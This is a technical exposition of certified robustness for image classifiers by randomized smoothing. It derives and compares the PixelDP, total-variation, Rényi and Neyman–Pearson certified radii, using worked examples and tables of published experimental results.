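Most of the loss in the running example comes from the constant in the Gaussian mechanism. At the edge of the certified radius, where ε = 0.94 and μ = 0.39, the classical formula gives γ = 0.069. The smallest valid γ is about 0.0016, more than forty times smaller. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, trace the excess to two steps in the classical proof. The tail bound is loose, since the true probability that the privacy loss exceeds ε is only 0.013 here. The proof also counts that whole probability toward γ, although the definition requires only the part that exceeds e^ε times the same event's probability under the other distribution.

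The classical formula also rules out small values of ε, because the noise it requires goes to infinity as ε goes to 0. Balle and Wang proved that Gaussian noise with σ = ‖δ‖/(2γ) satisfies the definition with ε = 0. The robustness condition then becomes p_A > p_B + 2γ, and substituting γ = ‖δ‖/(2σ) gives a radius of σ(p_A − p_B). For the running example, this much simpler formula gives 0.8σ, or 0.4, which is twice the radius from PixelDP's calibration. Replacing γ = ‖δ‖/(2σ) with the smallest valid γ in the same robustness condition increases the certified radius to 0.52.

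The limit on ε does not affect the running example, where the best value is already below 1. It matters when p_A is close to 1, and it produces the ceiling of 0.57σ. Dropping the limit would be unsafe. Balle and Wang showed that for large ε the required noise shrinks no faster than 1/√ε, whereas the noise given by the classical formula shrinks like 1/ε, so the formula would eventually give too little noise.

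The rest of the loss comes from applying one inequality, with one value of ε, to both classes. At the edge of the radius, the lower bound for the top class and the upper bound for the runner-up meet at 0.325. With only two classes, the shares must add up to 1, but these bounds add up to 0.65, so the proof allows for a case that cannot occur. Cohen and colleagues later proved that the lowest possible share for the top class at that distance is 0.81.

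A small change to the argument recovers part of this. The classes other than the top one have a combined share of 0.1 at x, so it is enough to show that this share stays below one half. The condition becomes 0.1e^ε + γ < 0.5, and the radius rises from 0.195 to 0.271 even with the classical calibration and ε at its limit of 1. Replacing the classical calibration with exact privacy accounting raises the radius further, to 0.641.

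### Results in 2018

Lecuyer and colleagues built each network for a design radius L, choosing the noise so that ε = 1 and γ = 0.05 for perturbations of that size. With a sensitivity of 1, this makes the noise level about 2.54 times L. These are their 2018 accuracies on unaltered images, with the ceiling of 0.57σ worked out for each noise level:

| | No defence | L = 0.1 | L = 0.3 | L = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
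| Noise level σ | none | 0.25 | 0.76 | 2.54 |
| Ceiling on the radius | none | 0.14 | 0.43 | 1.45 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.5% | 68.3% | 57.7% | 37.7% |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 95.5% | 87.0% | 70.9% | 44.3% |

On ImageNet, the network built for L = 0.1 had a certified accuracy of 59% at radius 0.09, and the network built for L = 0.3 had 40% at radius 0.2. A perturbation of norm 0.09 can change a single pixel value by 23 of the 255 brightness levels. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was about 60% at radius 0.1. These radii were small, but earlier certified methods had worked only on much smaller networks and datasets.

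The ceiling also explains a pattern in the CIFAR-10 results. The network built for L = 0.1 had higher certified accuracy at small radii, but the network built for L = 0.3 overtook it at a radius of 0.14. That is the largest radius the formula can certify at the first network's noise level, however confident its predictions are.

The networks withstood attacks far larger than their certificates covered. Lecuyer and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on 1,000 images per dataset, averaging the gradient over 20 noise draws at each step. At a perturbation norm of 0.5 on ImageNet, accuracy fell to 11% for the undefended network but stayed above 60% for the L = 0.1 network, whose certificates end at 0.14. At a norm of 1.5, accuracy was 0% for the undefended network and 30% for the L = 0.1 network. An attack can only give an upper estimate of robustness, so part of the gap between certified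 and measured robustness may be due to the attack's weakness, but part must be due to the looseness of the bound.

On CIFAR-10, PixelDP roughly matched the strongest empirical defence of the time, a network that Madry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples, for L2 perturbations up to a norm of about 1.2. It did worse against attackers limited only in how much they could change each value. With changes of up to 0.01 per value, its accuracy was 69%, 8 percentage points below the Madry network's.

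A system can also use certificates to act only on predictions with a large enough certified radius. When Lecuyer and colleagues kept only the CIFAR-10 predictions with a certified radius above 0.05, more than 60% of the images remained, and the network classified 93.9% of those correctly. Under attacks with a norm of up to about 1.1, these predictions were up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the Madry network's.

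Most of the extra computation is in prediction. Training took at most 1.5% longer per step than for an ordinary network, but certifying one image typically needed 300 noisy runs and 42 times the computation of a single run. Networks trained without noise had almost no certified accuracy.

Lecuyer and colleagues mostly averaged scores, but in an appendix they also tried counting votes. Voting gave higher certified accuracy, partly because it pushes the class averages further apart and partly because counts allow tighter confidence intervals. It gave slightly lower accuracy under actual attack.

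With noise of standard deviation 0.25, the PixelDP formula cannot certify a radius above 0.14. At the same noise level, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 in 2019. The bounds were not the only difference, since the networks also differed and Cohen and colleagues added the noise to the image. But their theorem also applies to noise added after a first layer with sensitivity at most 1, if the rest of the network is treated as the base classifier, so the 2018 PixelDP networks would have had larger certificates without retraining. Cohen and colleagues renamed the method "randomized smoothing" because their proof no longer used differential privacy. By then, Li and colleagues had already enlarged the radius by using the Rényi divergence instead of ε and γ.

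## Divergence bounds between the two noise distributions

PixelDP measures the difference between two noise distributions with a pair of numbers, ε and γ. Li and colleagues instead used a divergence, a single number that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The certified radius depends heavily on which divergence is chosen and how the proof uses it.

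### From noise to votes

A perturbation δ shifts the distribution of noisy images from N(x, σ²I) to N(x + δ, σ²I). The base classifier f assigns a class to each noisy image, so each of these distributions produces a distribution of votes over the classes. In the running example (σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1), the votes at x split 90 to 10, and the split at x + δ is unknown.

The proof then takes three steps:

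1. Calculate the divergence between the two clouds. For Gaussian noise, it depends only on the scaled shift μ = ‖δ‖/σ.
2. Use the fact that the two vote distributions cannot be further apart than the two clouds.
3. Calculate the smallest divergence between the votes at x and any votes with a different winner. If the clouds are closer together than that, the winner is the same at x + δ.

The second step is the data-processing inequality, which *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) summarizes as "post-processing cannot increase information". Like the post-processing property of differential privacy, it holds for any f.

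Sorting noisy images into classes discards information about which distribution they came from. An image's likelihood ratio is its density under the shifted distribution divided by its density under the original one. The further this ratio is from 1, the more evidence the image provides about its source. The class provides only the average ratio of its images, weighted by their probability under the original distribution. Suppose only two noisy images are labeled "cat", and they are equally likely under the original distribution but have ratios of 0.5 and 1.5. Their average ratio is 1, so the label provides no evidence about the source, although each image does.

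### Total variation

The simplest choice is the total variation distance, the largest difference that any single event can have between its probabilities under the two distributions. For two Gaussian clouds, that event is "the noisy image is nearer to x than to x + δ". Its probability is Φ(μ/2) under noise around x and 1 − Φ(μ/2) under noise around x + δ, so the distance is

2Φ(μ/2) − 1.

A class's share of the vote is the probability of an event. Moving from x to x + δ can therefore lower the top class's share by at most this distance and raise the runner-up's by at most the same amount. The winner cannot change while the margin p_A − p_B is more than twice the distance. Solving for ‖δ‖ = σμ gives

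R = 2σ Φ⁻¹(1/2 + (p_A − p_B)/4).

In the running example the margin is 0.8, so the total variation distance can be up to 0.4. Since Φ⁻¹(0.7) ≈ 0.524, the radius is about 1.05σ, or 0.524. PixelDP's robustness condition gives the same radius with the smallest valid γ at ε = 0, because that γ is the total variation distance.

This short argument certifies a radius more than twice the 0.195 from PixelDP's own calibration, but the radius is also limited. The margin cannot exceed 1, so the radius cannot exceed 2σΦ⁻¹(0.75), or about 1.35σ. At that distance, the probability of the event with the largest difference falls by 0.5, from 0.75 to 0.25. A class with 99.9% of the vote would lose much less than that, but the total variation bound allows the same loss for every class.

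### The Rényi divergence between shifted Gaussians

Li and colleagues used the Rényi divergence. For distributions P and Q and an order α > 1, it is

D_α(Q‖P) = (1/(α − 1)) ln E_P[(Q/P)^α],

where Q/P is the likelihood ratio and E_P is an average over points drawn from P. Raising the ratio to a power above 1 magnifies large ratios, so higher orders give more weight to points that are much more likely under Q than under P. As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the most common measure of this kind in machine learning. As α grows without limit, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio.

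For the two clouds, only the part of the noise that points along δ matters. Let t be that part in units of σ, so that t is a standard normal variable under noise around x. The likelihood ratio is then exp(μt − μ²/2). Since the average of e^(st) over a standard normal t is e^(s²/2), the average of the ratio's α-th power is exp(α(α − 1)μ²/2). Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 leaves

D_α = αμ²/2.

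The number of pixels does not appear, so a larger image needs no correction.

### The least divergence that changes the winner

The third step asks how small the divergence from the votes at x can be if the winner changes. Li and colleagues showed that the smallest divergence occurs when the top class and the runner-up tie. Going past a tie, or promoting a class with fewer votes than the runner-up, makes the divergence larger. The other classes keep their proportions to one another. Only the height of the tie is left to choose, and it depends on a kind of average of p_A and p_B called a power mean:

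m = ((p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α))/2)^(1/(1−α)).

For α > 1 the exponent 1 − α is negative, so m is below the ordinary average of p_A and p_B. With S = 1 − p_A − p_B + 2m, the divergence reaches its minimum, −ln S, when the two leading classes each have a share of m/S and every other class has its original share divided by S.

The original papers contain two misprints. The appendix of Li and colleagues has a sign error in the tied shares. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) states them correctly. When Cohen and colleagues restate the bound in their appendix, they print the outer exponent as 1 − α instead of 1/(1 − α).

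The prediction cannot change while αμ²/2 is below −ln S. Solving for ‖δ‖ and taking the best order gives the certificate of Li and colleagues:

R = sup over α > 1 of σ √(−(2/α) ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2m)).

As with ε in PixelDP, the certifier is free to choose α.

In the running example, the best order is about 1.45. The steps are:

- p_A^(−0.45) = 1.049 and p_B^(−0.45) = 2.818, with an average of 1.933.
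- m = 1.933^(−1/0.45) = 0.231, so S = 0.462 and −ln S = 0.772.
- The divergence between the clouds is 1.45μ²/2, which reaches 0.772 at μ = 1.032.

The radius is therefore 1.03σ, or 0.516. With two classes, the only possible tie is 50 to 50, and substituting it into the definition of the divergence also gives 0.772. The radius changes little when α is near its best value. It is 0.505 at α = 2 and as α approaches 1, but falls to 0.379 at α = 5.

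The next table compares the radii at σ = 0.5 with p_B = 1 − p_A:

| p_A | PixelDP | Total variation | Rényi | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.030 | 0.126 | 0.101 | 0.127 |
| 0.9 | 0.195 | 0.524 | 0.516 | 0.641 |
| 0.99 | 0.277 | 0.659 | 0.954 | 1.163 |
| 0.999 | 0.284 | 0.673 | 1.288 | 1.545 |
| 1 | 0.285 | 0.674 | unlimited | unlimited |

The Rényi radius is slightly smaller than the total variation radius in the running example, but becomes larger once p_A passes about 0.91. It keeps growing after that because m goes to zero with the runner-up's share. For every finite entry in the table, it is about 80% to 83% of the radius of Cohen and colleagues. Li and colleagues compared their bound with PixelDP's over many pairs of p_A and p_B, choosing the best ε and γ each time. Their bound was always larger, and more than twice as large when the two shares were far apart.

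Much of this gain comes from treating the votes as one distribution whose shares add up to 1. Pinot and colleagues also derived a Rényi condition in 2021, but they bounded the top class and the runner-up separately, as PixelDP does. Their condition certifies only 0.396 in the running example. The direction of the comparison also matters. Li and colleagues measured how far the votes at x + δ are from those at x. Khilji and colleagues show that reversing the comparison, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives a bound that cannot exceed σ√(2 ln 2), or about 1.18σ. This bound certifies 0.429 in the example.

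### Stability training and the experiments

The bound is stronger when the base classifier gives the same answer on nearly all noisy copies of an image, so Li and colleagues trained the classifier with stability training, an existing technique for classifying noisy images. Its loss combines the usual loss on clean images with a term that penalises differences between the network's class scores on a clean image and on a copy with Gaussian noise. Ordinary noise augmentation instead trains the network to predict the right label on the noisy copy.

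Li and colleagues tested small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With noise of standard deviation 0.7 on MNIST, they certified at least 51% accuracy against every perturbation of norm below 1.4. A total variation bound could not certify any image beyond norm 0.94 at that noise level. They used 95% confidence intervals for the vote shares, a looser standard than the 99.9% that Cohen and colleagues mostly used, and multiplied each certified accuracy by 0.95 to allow for this.

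The strongest competing certificates at the time came from Wong and colleagues, who used linear programming to bound how far a perturbation can move a network's output. Wong and colleagues trained either a single network or a cascade, a series of networks in which later ones handle the images that earlier ones cannot certify. The comparison used a perturbation norm of 1.58 on MNIST and 36 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, or about 0.14, on CIFAR-10:

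| | MNIST, certified | MNIST, unaltered images | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, single network | 43.5% | 88.2% | 53.0% | 61.2% |
| Wong and colleagues, cascade | 74.6% | 81.4% | 58.7% | 68.8% |
| Li and colleagues | 69.0% | 98.9% | 65.6% | 80.5% |

On MNIST the cascade certified more images, but it misclassified almost a fifth of the unaltered digits. On CIFAR-10 Li and colleagues' method certified more images and classified more unaltered ones correctly. The table compares whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the bound from that of the network and its training. When Li and colleagues trained a network without the stability term, its certified accuracy was clearly lower. PixelDP's curves were lower than theirs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their method was practical on ImageNet because it adds almost no computation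 to training.

They attacked their classifiers too, averaging the gradient over noise draws as Athalye and colleagues recommend. They compared the results with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that had won a 2018 robustness competition. Their method was slightly less accurate than TRADES under small perturbations and more accurate under large ones. When they removed the noise at prediction time and kept the stability training, the network was vulnerable again. So the protection came from the noise, and stability training only reduced the accuracy lost by adding it.

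The measured accuracy under attack was well above the certified accuracy. Li and colleagues suggested that the bound might be loose or that stronger attacks might exist. Cohen and colleagues soon showed that the bound was loose by proving a larger radius from the same information. Li and colleagues replied that stability training generally works better than the noise augmentation Cohen and colleagues used. Stability training can be combined with the larger radius.

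### Other uses of the Rényi argument

In 2019 Pinot and colleagues applied the same tools to a randomized classifier that adds noise once and returns the resulting class, with no vote. They asked how much an attacker could reduce its average accuracy over a dataset, whereas a smoothing certificate concerns a single image. They chose the Rényi divergence because it is easy to compute for Gaussian noise and a bound on it also bounds the total variation distance.

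They proved that the loss of accuracy is at most

1 − e^(−D) E[e^(−H)],

where D is the limit on the Rényi divergence and H is the entropy of the classifier's answers, which is larger when the answers are more evenly spread. This bound is loose. For an image whose answers split 90 to 10, e^(−H) is about 0.72, so the formula allows a loss of 28 percentage points even when D is zero and there is no perturbation at all. Their 2021 paper has a simpler bound without this problem, in which the loss is at most the total variation distance, 2Φ(μ/2) − 1. A perturbation as long as the noise level can then cost at most 38 points. On CIFAR-10 they reported a classifier with 82% accuracy on unaltered images and a guaranteed 45% against perturbations of norm 0.5.

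Accuracy under actual attacks was higher. In the 2019 experiments, a CIFAR-10 network with noise of standard deviation 0.32, on pixel values from −1 to 1, was 87.6% accurate on unaltered images and 51.2% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 87.3% and 46.8%. The attack averaged 80 noise draws per step, and Pinot and colleagues acknowledged that many more draws would weaken their results.

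The Rényi bound can also apply where the larger radius of Cohen and colleagues does not. Some systems discard noisy copies on which the network is unsure and count votes only among the rest. The fraction of copies they keep changes as the image moves, so putting the remaining vote shares into the standard formula can certify a distance at which the answer has already changed. Khilji and colleagues proved that for certain filters the divergence between the two distributions of kept copies is still at most αμ²/2, which is enough for the argument of Li and colleagues. They tested one such filter on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer set of images in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. At radius 0.2, the Rényi bound certified 892 images, while using each class's share of all the copies, including the discarded ones, certified 725. Ordinary smoothing without a filter certified the most, 948.

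### What a single divergence loses

The Rényi proof bounds the divergence between the two vote distributions by αμ²/2, but no classifier can reach this bound. Reaching it would require all noisy images in a class to have the same likelihood ratio, so that grouping them loses no information about which Gaussian they came from. This is impossible because the ratio takes every positive value and f has only finitely many classes.

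In the running example, the proof certifies a radius of 0.516, while the true radius is 0.641. At the true radius, where μ = 1.28, the divergence of order 1.45 between the two noise distributions is 1.19. The most fragile classifier reaches a 50 to 50 tie there, and the divergence of the same order between that tie and the original 90 to 10 split is only 0.772. About a third of the divergence between the noise distributions therefore has no effect on the votes, but the proof has to allow for all of it having one. Trying every order doesn't remove the loss, because it occurs at each order and the supremum only picks the order that gives the largest radius.

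Total variation gives the exact drop in probability for one event, whose probability falls from Φ(μ/2) to 1 − Φ(μ/2). When p_A is close to one half, the most fragile classifier returns the top class on nearly the same event, and the table shows almost no loss from using the total variation bound at p_A = 0.6. When p_A is 0.9, that classifier returns the top class on a different event, whose probability falls less. At a distance of 0.524, the total variation bound allows the top class to fall to 50%, but Cohen and colleagues' result implies that it keeps at least 59%.

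The looseness of a divergence bound also depends on the noise. Li and colleagues extended their argument to L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values, by using Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on either side of its centre. The likelihood ratio between two shifted Laplace distributions has a finite maximum, so α can go to infinity, and the radius becomes −λ ln(1 − p_A + p_B), where λ is the scale of the noise. For p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 1.61λ. Li and colleagues cite a later proof that the formula is tight for two classes. Unlike the Gaussian ratio, the Laplace ratio stays at its maximum over a whole region of space, and a class can lie entirely inside that region.

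A tight proof for Gaussian noise must account for the event that the worst-case classifier uses. One can find that event directly, as Cohen and colleagues did, or replace the single divergence with the whole family of hockey-stick divergences, which give the smallest valid γ for every ε.

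## The Neyman–Pearson proof of the radius

To prove the radius, Cohen and colleagues fix one perturbation δ and consider every possible base classifier. The certifier knows only that the real network f returns the top class, A, on at least a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. Among all classifiers with that property, the proof finds the one that returns A least often on noisy copies of x + δ. The real network must return A at least that often, because it is one of the candidates.

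The candidates can behave very differently. In the running example (σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1), take a perturbation of norm 0.5, so that the scaled shift μ is 1. Consider three classifiers with flat decision boundaries, each of which returns class A on exactly 90% of the noisy copies of x:

- If the boundary runs parallel to δ, moving the image by δ changes nothing, and class A keeps 90%.
- If the boundary is perpendicular to δ and lies behind x, the perturbation moves the cloud away from it, and class A's share rises to 98.9%.
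- If the boundary is perpendicular to δ and lies ahead of x, the perturbation moves the cloud towards it, and class A's share falls to 61.1%.

Cohen and colleagues proved that no classifier, with a boundary of any shape, can take class A below 61.1% here.

### A test between two clouds

The proof uses a classical hypothesis-testing problem. An observer receives a single noisy image and has to decide whether it came from the Gaussian centered at x or the one centered at x + δ. Saying "shifted" when the image came from the Gaussian at x is a false alarm, and saying "not shifted" when it came from the one at x + δ is a miss.

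Any classifier can serve as such a test if the observer reads class A as "not shifted" and every other class as "shifted". Its false-alarm rate is then at most 1 − p_A, or 10% in the example, and its miss rate is class A's share around x + δ. The worst classifier for the defender is therefore the test with the lowest miss rate among all tests with a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 that this test compares the likelihood ratio with a fixed threshold.

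A toy case with only four possible images shows why:

| Image | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the original distribution | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Probability under the shifted distribution | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 4 |

Suppose that class A must have a share of 0.7 under the original distribution. If it consists of images a, c and d, its share after the shift is 0.8, but if it consists of a and b, its share is only 0.3. The worst classifier gives class A the images with the lowest ratios of shifted to original probability first and stops when their total original probability reaches 0.7. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) similarly describes the least robust model as one that assigns the class to points that are likely around the clean input and unlikely around the perturbed one.

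### The lemma and its proof

Let P be the original distribution and Q the shifted one, with densities P(v) and Q(v) at a noisy image v. Let h(v) be the probability that f returns a given class at v. For an ordinary network, h(v) is always 0 or 1, but the proof also holds for values in between. The class's share of the vote is the average of h, written E_P[h] at x and E_Q[h] at x + δ.

The lemma gives a lower bound on the top class's probability under Q. Let S be the set of images v whose likelihood ratio Q(v)/P(v) is at most k, for some k > 0, and let P(S) and Q(S) be the probabilities of S under P and Q. If E_P[h] ≥ P(S), then E_Q[h] ≥ Q(S).

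The proof rests on one product, in which 1_S(v) equals 1 if v is in S and 0 if it is not:

(h(v) − 1_S(v)) × (Q(v) − kP(v)).

1. Inside S, the first factor is h(v) − 1, which is at most 0 because h(v) is a probability. The second factor is also at most 0, by the definition of S. The product is therefore at least 0.
2. Outside S, the first factor is h(v), which is at least 0, and the second is positive. The product is again at least 0.
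3. Since the product is never negative, neither is its integral over all images. Multiplying out the integral gives E_Q[h] − Q(S) − k(E_P[h] − P(S)) ≥ 0.
4. By assumption E_P[h] − P(S) is at least 0, and k is positive. Therefore E_Q[h] ≥ Q(S).

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) uses the same argument to prove a more general lemma, which applies when the class's probability is known under several distributions instead of one.

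For rival classes, the proof needs an upper bound on E_Q[h]. Let T be the set of images whose ratio is at least k. If E_P[h] ≤ P(T), then E_Q[h] ≤ Q(T). The proof uses the same product with T in place of S. At every point, one factor is at most 0 and the other is at least 0, so the product is never positive and both inequalities reverse.

To use the lower bound, the certifier chooses k so that P(S) equals p_A exactly. This is not always possible. In the toy case, a class with a share of 0.5 would have to include image a and a third of image b. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) avoids this problem by requiring each exact value of the ratio to have probability zero. Gaussian noise meets this condition because its ratio varies continuously.

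When E_P[h] = P(S), the integral of the product in step 3 equals E_Q[h] − Q(S), the amount by which a classifier's share at x + δ exceeds the worst case. The integral is zero only if f returns the class on S and nowhere else, apart from sets of probability zero. Every other classifier with the same share at x therefore has a strictly larger share at x + δ.

### The likelihood ratio of two Gaussians

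Nothing so far depends on the noise being Gaussian. To find the set S, the proof now needs the ratio for two Gaussian clouds. The density of N(x, σ²I) at v is proportional to exp(−‖v − x‖²/(2σ²)), and the density of N(x + δ, σ²I) has the same form with v − x − δ in place of v − x. The constants cancel, and the ratio is

exp((‖v − x‖² − ‖v − x − δ‖²)/(2σ²)).

Expanding the second square gives ‖v − x‖² − 2δ·(v − x) + ‖δ‖², where the dot stands for the dot product of two vectors. The terms ‖v − x‖² cancel too, because both clouds have the same σ, and the ratio becomes

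exp(δ·(v − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)).

The likelihood ratio depends on the noisy image v only through the dot product δ·(v − x). It increases in the direction of δ and is constant in every perpendicular direction. Let t = δ·(v − x)/(σ‖δ‖), which is how far v lies from x in the direction of δ, in units of σ. Then the ratio is exp(μt − μ²/2), the expression used to derive the Rényi divergence. It equals 1 on the plane halfway between x and x + δ, where t = μ/2.

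The images with a ratio of at most k are therefore those with t below some cutoff, and they form a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Conversely, every cutoff corresponds to some positive k, so the lemma applies to every such half-space.

### Two classes

For noisy copies of x, t is a standard normal variable. The half-space t ≤ Φ⁻¹(p_A) then has probability exactly p_A, which makes it the worst case for class A. For noisy copies of x + δ, t is again normal with standard deviation 1, but its mean is μ. The same half-space has probability

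Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − μ),

and by the lemma class A's share at x + δ cannot be smaller than this.

With two classes, g still returns class A as long as its share exceeds one half. The lower bound exceeds one half when Φ⁻¹(p_A) − μ is positive, that is, when μ < Φ⁻¹(p_A). Since μ = ‖δ‖/σ, the certified radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

In the running example, the worst classifier has a flat boundary 1.2816σ, or 0.641, from x, and the perturbation moves x straight toward it. This distance equals the certified radius, so a perturbation of length 0.641 puts x on the boundary, with half of the cloud on each side.

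The worst half-space depends on the direction of δ, but the bound depends only on the length of δ. The certificate therefore covers every direction equally, even though no single classifier is worst in all of them. For example, if class A's share under a half-space classifier falls to 61.1% for a perturbation δ, it rises to 98.9% for −δ.

A lower bound on p_A can replace p_A in the formula, since the lemma requires only that the class's share at x be at least P(S). A program can therefore certify a radius from an estimate of p_A, as long as the estimate is no greater than p_A.

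### More than two classes

With more classes, the top class can win with less than half the vote, so the proof has to limit how much a rival can gain. Take one rival class, with a share of at most p_B at x. Its best case at x + δ is a half-space at the far end of the cloud, on the side towards which δ points. The half-space t ≥ −Φ⁻¹(p_B) has probability p_B at x, because the normal distribution is symmetric. At x + δ, where t has mean μ, its probability is

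Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + μ),

and by the upper-bound half of the lemma the rival's share cannot exceed this.

The top class is certain to beat the rival if its lower bound is above the rival's upper bound:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − μ) > Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + μ).

Φ is an increasing function, so this is the same as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − μ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + μ, or 2μ < Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B). Multiplying by σ/2 gives the full formula:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

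With two classes p_B = 1 − p_A, so Φ⁻¹(p_B) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A) and the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

In the running example, the two bounds move towards each other as the perturbation grows:

| ‖δ‖ | μ | Top class at least | Runner-up at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.217 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.611 | 0.389 |
| 0.641 | 1.2816 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.414 | 0.586 |

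At a distance of 0.5, the top class still leads by at least 22 percentage points. The bounds meet at 0.641, and beyond that the theorem no longer guarantees the prediction. Unlike PixelDP's bounds, these add up to 1 in every row, as the shares of two classes must.

The proof can compare the top class with one other class at a time without weakening the result, because the prediction changes only if some class catches up with the top class. Each class's upper bound depends only on its own share at x, so, as in PixelDP's proof, a radius that keeps the runner-up from catching up works for all the other classes too.

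Suppose four classes have vote shares of 0.45, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.15 at x. The radius is half the difference between Φ⁻¹(0.45) = −0.126 and Φ⁻¹(0.2) = −0.842, multiplied by σ, which gives 0.358σ, or 0.179 at σ = 0.5. At that distance the top class has at least 31.4% of the vote, each of the two middle classes has at most 31.4%, and the last class has at most 24.9%. These bounds add up to more than 100%, so the rivals cannot all reach their upper bounds at once. The radius is still tight, because one rival is enough to change the prediction, and a single classifier can take the top class to its lower bound and one rival to its upper bound at the same time.

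### The shortcut p_B = 1 − p_A

Cohen and colleagues' certification program runs f on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then on 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p_A. It sets p_B to 1 − p_A instead of estimating it. This treats all the other classes as one, so the two-class formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) applies. The program abstains if the lower bound on p_A is not above one half, which is usually the case when the guessed class is wrong.

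No other class can have probability above 1 − p_A, so the shortcut is always valid and never certifies a larger radius than the full formula. Cohen and colleagues justified it by observing that votes that don't go to the top class usually go to a single runner-up. When that is true, as in the running example, the shortcut reduces the certified radius little or not at all.

The shortcut gives a much smaller radius than the full formula when the remaining votes are spread over several classes. With p_A = 0.6, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the full formula certifies a radius of 0.384 and the shortcut 0.127. With the shares of 0.45 and 0.2 from the last example, the shortcut certifies nothing, because it merges the other classes into one rival with 55% of the vote.

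Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, measured the loss from the shortcut on a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 1. The average certified radius was 0.50 with the shortcut and 0.61 with a separate bound on p_B. Heavy noise makes the difference larger because, as Delattre and colleagues point out, it spreads the votes more widely.

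The separate bound on the runner-up adds two statistical complications, and Voráček shows that neither matters much. Either bound could now be wrong, so the program has to divide its allowed failure probability of 0.1% between them. In the running example, with 90,000 of 100,000 copies assigned to the top class, halving the failure probability lowers the bound on p_A by only about 0.0002. The true runner-up is also unknown, but the program can bound the probability of the class that came second in the sample. Even if that isn't the true runner-up, it received at least as many votes, so its upper bound is at least as high and the certificate is still valid.

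The shortcut is still common. Khilji and colleagues use the full formula in their theory but the shortcut in all their plots for trained networks, because the code they built on uses it.

### Noise level, dimension and confidence

The proof bounds μ, the L2 norm of the perturbation δ divided by σ, so the radius is proportional to σ at fixed vote shares. As in the Rényi bound, the radius does not depend on the input dimension. The two Gaussians differ only along δ, so a test to distinguish them needs only that one direction, even for an ImageNet-sized input with 150,528 dimensions.

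The length of the noise, by contrast, grows with the number of pixels. It is close to σ√d for an image with d values, because the squared length is a sum of d terms that average σ² each. At σ = 0.5, this is about 28 for a CIFAR-10 image and 194 for an ImageNet-sized one, but the certified radius in the running example is 0.641 for both. On ImageNet, f's outputs on a thin shell about 194 from x therefore determine g's prediction within 0.641 of x, and the certifier doesn't need to examine f inside that region. Along δ, however, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5, slightly less than the certified radius.

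Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise. In their example, a hummingbird is easy to recognise at 224 × 224 pixels under noise of σ = 0.5 but not at 56 × 56. This answers the concern that a fixed radius may be a weaker guarantee for larger images, since the same L2 norm spread over more pixels changes each pixel less.

They also proved that any smoothed classifier for small images can be converted into one for images with twice as many pixels on each side, with twice the certified radius. The new base classifier averages every 2 × 2 block of pixels and passes the result to the old one. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the large image can have noise of σ = 1.0 while the old classifier still receives noise of σ = 0.5. The vote shares stay the same and σ doubles, so the radius doubles too, from 0.641 to 1.28 in the running example.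 The norm of a perturbation also doubles when each of its pixels becomes a 2 × 2 block of the same value, so the radius grows in proportion to perturbations enlarged with the image.

The radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1, but certifying a large radius takes many samples. Even if f returns the same class on every copy, certifying a radius of 4σ with at most a 0.1% chance of error takes about 218,000 copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

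### A proof in one dimension

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) derived the same bound in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* by first reducing the problem to a single variable. Their proof does not mention hypothesis tests, and it covers any base function with values between 0 and 1, so it applies to averaged scores as well as votes.

1. Rotate the coordinates so that x is at the origin and δ points along the first axis. Gaussian noise with the same σ in every direction looks the same after a rotation, so this changes nothing.
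2. Average the base function over the noise in all the other coordinates. The result is a function of one variable with values between 0 and 1. Its average over one-dimensional noise centred at 0 is the class's share at x, and its average over noise centred at ‖δ‖ is the share at x + δ.
3. Replace the noise along the first axis by its percentile y, which runs from 0 to 1. In this scale the noise at x is uniform, so the share at x is simply the area under the function.
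4. In the same scale, the share at x + δ is a weighted area. The weight at y is exp(μΦ⁻¹(y) − μ²/2), the likelihood ratio again, and it increases with y.
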